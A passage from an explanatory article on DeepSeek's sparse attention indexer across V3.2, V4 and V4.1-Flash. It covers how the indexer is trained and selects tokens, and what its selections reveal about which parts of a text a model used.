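The sum is over the indexer's own heads. Each head j multiplies its query q by the token's key k, sets negative results to zero (ReLU), and multiplies by a weight w that depends on the querying position. These queries and keys are separate from those of the main attention, as *AttentionIndex* (2026) points out, so the score is not an attention weight.

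The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, which is 1.6 percent of a 128,000-token text. All the heads in a layer share the same selection, but the selection can differ between queries and between layers.

DeepSeek added the indexer to an existing model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, and trained it in two stages:

1. In a warm-up, the model kept its full attention and its other parameters stayed fixed. For each query, DeepSeek added up the attention weights over all heads and divided the totals so that they summed to 1. The indexer learned to match these totals, in 1,000 steps with 2.1 billion tokens of text.
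2. DeepSeek then switched on the selection and trained the whole model for 15,000 steps on 943.7 billion tokens. The main model learned to predict the next token with the restricted attention. The indexer still learned only from the summed attention weights, now compared over the selected tokens alone.

The indexer therefore approximates a sum of attention over heads, as in SpAtten's score, but for a single query in a single layer. Early tokens don't gain the advantage they get when a score adds attention from many positions, and totals from earlier layers don't carry over. The sum still weights every head equally.

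A small invented example shows the effect. Suppose a layer has three heads and each query can read only one of three tokens.

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Head 2 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Head 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Sum | 1.35 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| Target for the indexer | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.37 |

An indexer that exactly matches the target selects A. Head 3 then has to attend to A too, although it gave 0.90 of its attention to C. If the answer depends on head 3, the selection leaves out the most important token. This is less likely when the indexer can select 2,048 tokens, and the later training lets the model adapt to the selection.

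DeepSeek reports that its sparse model did not perform substantially worse than the earlier model on short or long texts. The sparse model scored four points higher on one independent long-text benchmark. As with pruning, these scores do not show that the model needed each selected token.

### What the selections can show

A selection shows more reliably than an ordinary attention map which tokens had no direct effect in a layer. If a query does not select a token, none of that layer's heads read the token directly for that query. With ordinary attention, a token with a tiny weight can still have some effect if its value vector is large.

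A token that sparse attention excludes for one query can still influence the answer through other tokens. Suppose a contract gives an end date on page 2 and a summary on page 30 repeats it. When the model writes the answer, its query may select the summary and skip page 2, but the summary's tokens may have attended to page 2 when the model processed them. The selection would show that the model used the summary but not whether information from page 2 had reached the answer through it.

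Being selected is much weaker evidence. The model fills all 2,048 places even if only three tokens are useful, so most selected tokens may have little effect on the answer. The main attention can also give a selected token almost no weight. The selected tokens are therefore best treated as candidates for what the model relied on.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the next generation, compresses the stored keys and values before the indexer selects from them. Each compressed entry blends the content of several neighbouring tokens, so a selection no longer identifies single tokens. The blocks of tokens overlap, so one token can contribute to two entries. If the indexer selects an entry that covers "the fee is not refundable", a reader cannot tell whether "fee" or "not" led to the selection.

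Every query in DeepSeek-V4 also reads a window of the most recent tokens, whatever the indexer selects. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two original V4 models, as having 41 layers with access to the whole text. In 21 of these layers, an indexer selects up to 512 entries per query, while the other 20 have no indexer and read everything in a cache compressed 128 to 1. The indexers can therefore make up to 21 × 512 = 10,752 selections for a single query, and more than a million for an answer of 100 tokens.

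DeepSeek-V4 also changes what the attention weights mean. Each head's softmax denominator includes a learned term that doesn't correspond to any token. If the exponentials of a head's scores sum to 1 and the learned term is 9, the weights on the tokens sum to only 0.1. This lets a head take in very little from the tokens without using the first one as an attention sink.

### The latest version

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a further redesign, with 552 billion parameters in its main network and support for texts of up to a million tokens. Unlike DeepSeek-V3.2, the model used sparse attention from the start of training, so it has no earlier full-attention version whose behaviour the sparse one might misrepresent. An explanation based on its links would concern the computation that the model originally learned.

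Other changes make the selections harder to interpret. The model has 40 layers, and the first two read only nearby tokens. The rest share some of their work, depending on which of three modes they use:

| Mode | Stored entries | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Full | the layer creates its own | the layer makes its own |
| Reindex | reused from an earlier layer | the layer makes its own |
| Reuse | reused from an earlier layer | reused from an earlier layer |

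A layer in Reuse mode reads the entries that an earlier layer's query selected. It calculates its own attention weights, but only over those entries. If the same passage appears in the selections of four successive layers, the indexer may have selected it only once, with the other three layers reusing that selection. Counting each layer's selection separately would then overstate the evidence that the passage was important.

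The second half of the network restricts the choice further. Its first Full layer scores the whole text and collects a pool of candidates, for example 2,048 blocks of 8 positions, or 16,384 positions. Later layers that make their own selection choose 512 from this pool. They cannot choose an entry outside it, even if their own indexers would have ranked that entry highly.

The stored entries in that half also come from the vectors at the end of the first 20 layers, not directly from the words. Those vectors can already contain content from many other positions, so a selected position may matter because of information that earlier layers copied there from another part of the text. Meister and colleagues found the same gap between words and internal positions in much smaller models.

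DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash on 10 September 2026 and began moving users of its V4 models to it (DeepSeek, 2026). The newest model in the company's release list is an update from 17 October, V4.1-Flash-1017. DeepSeek has published the September model's weights, so outside researchers can record its selections, delete the corresponding passages and measure how much the answers change.
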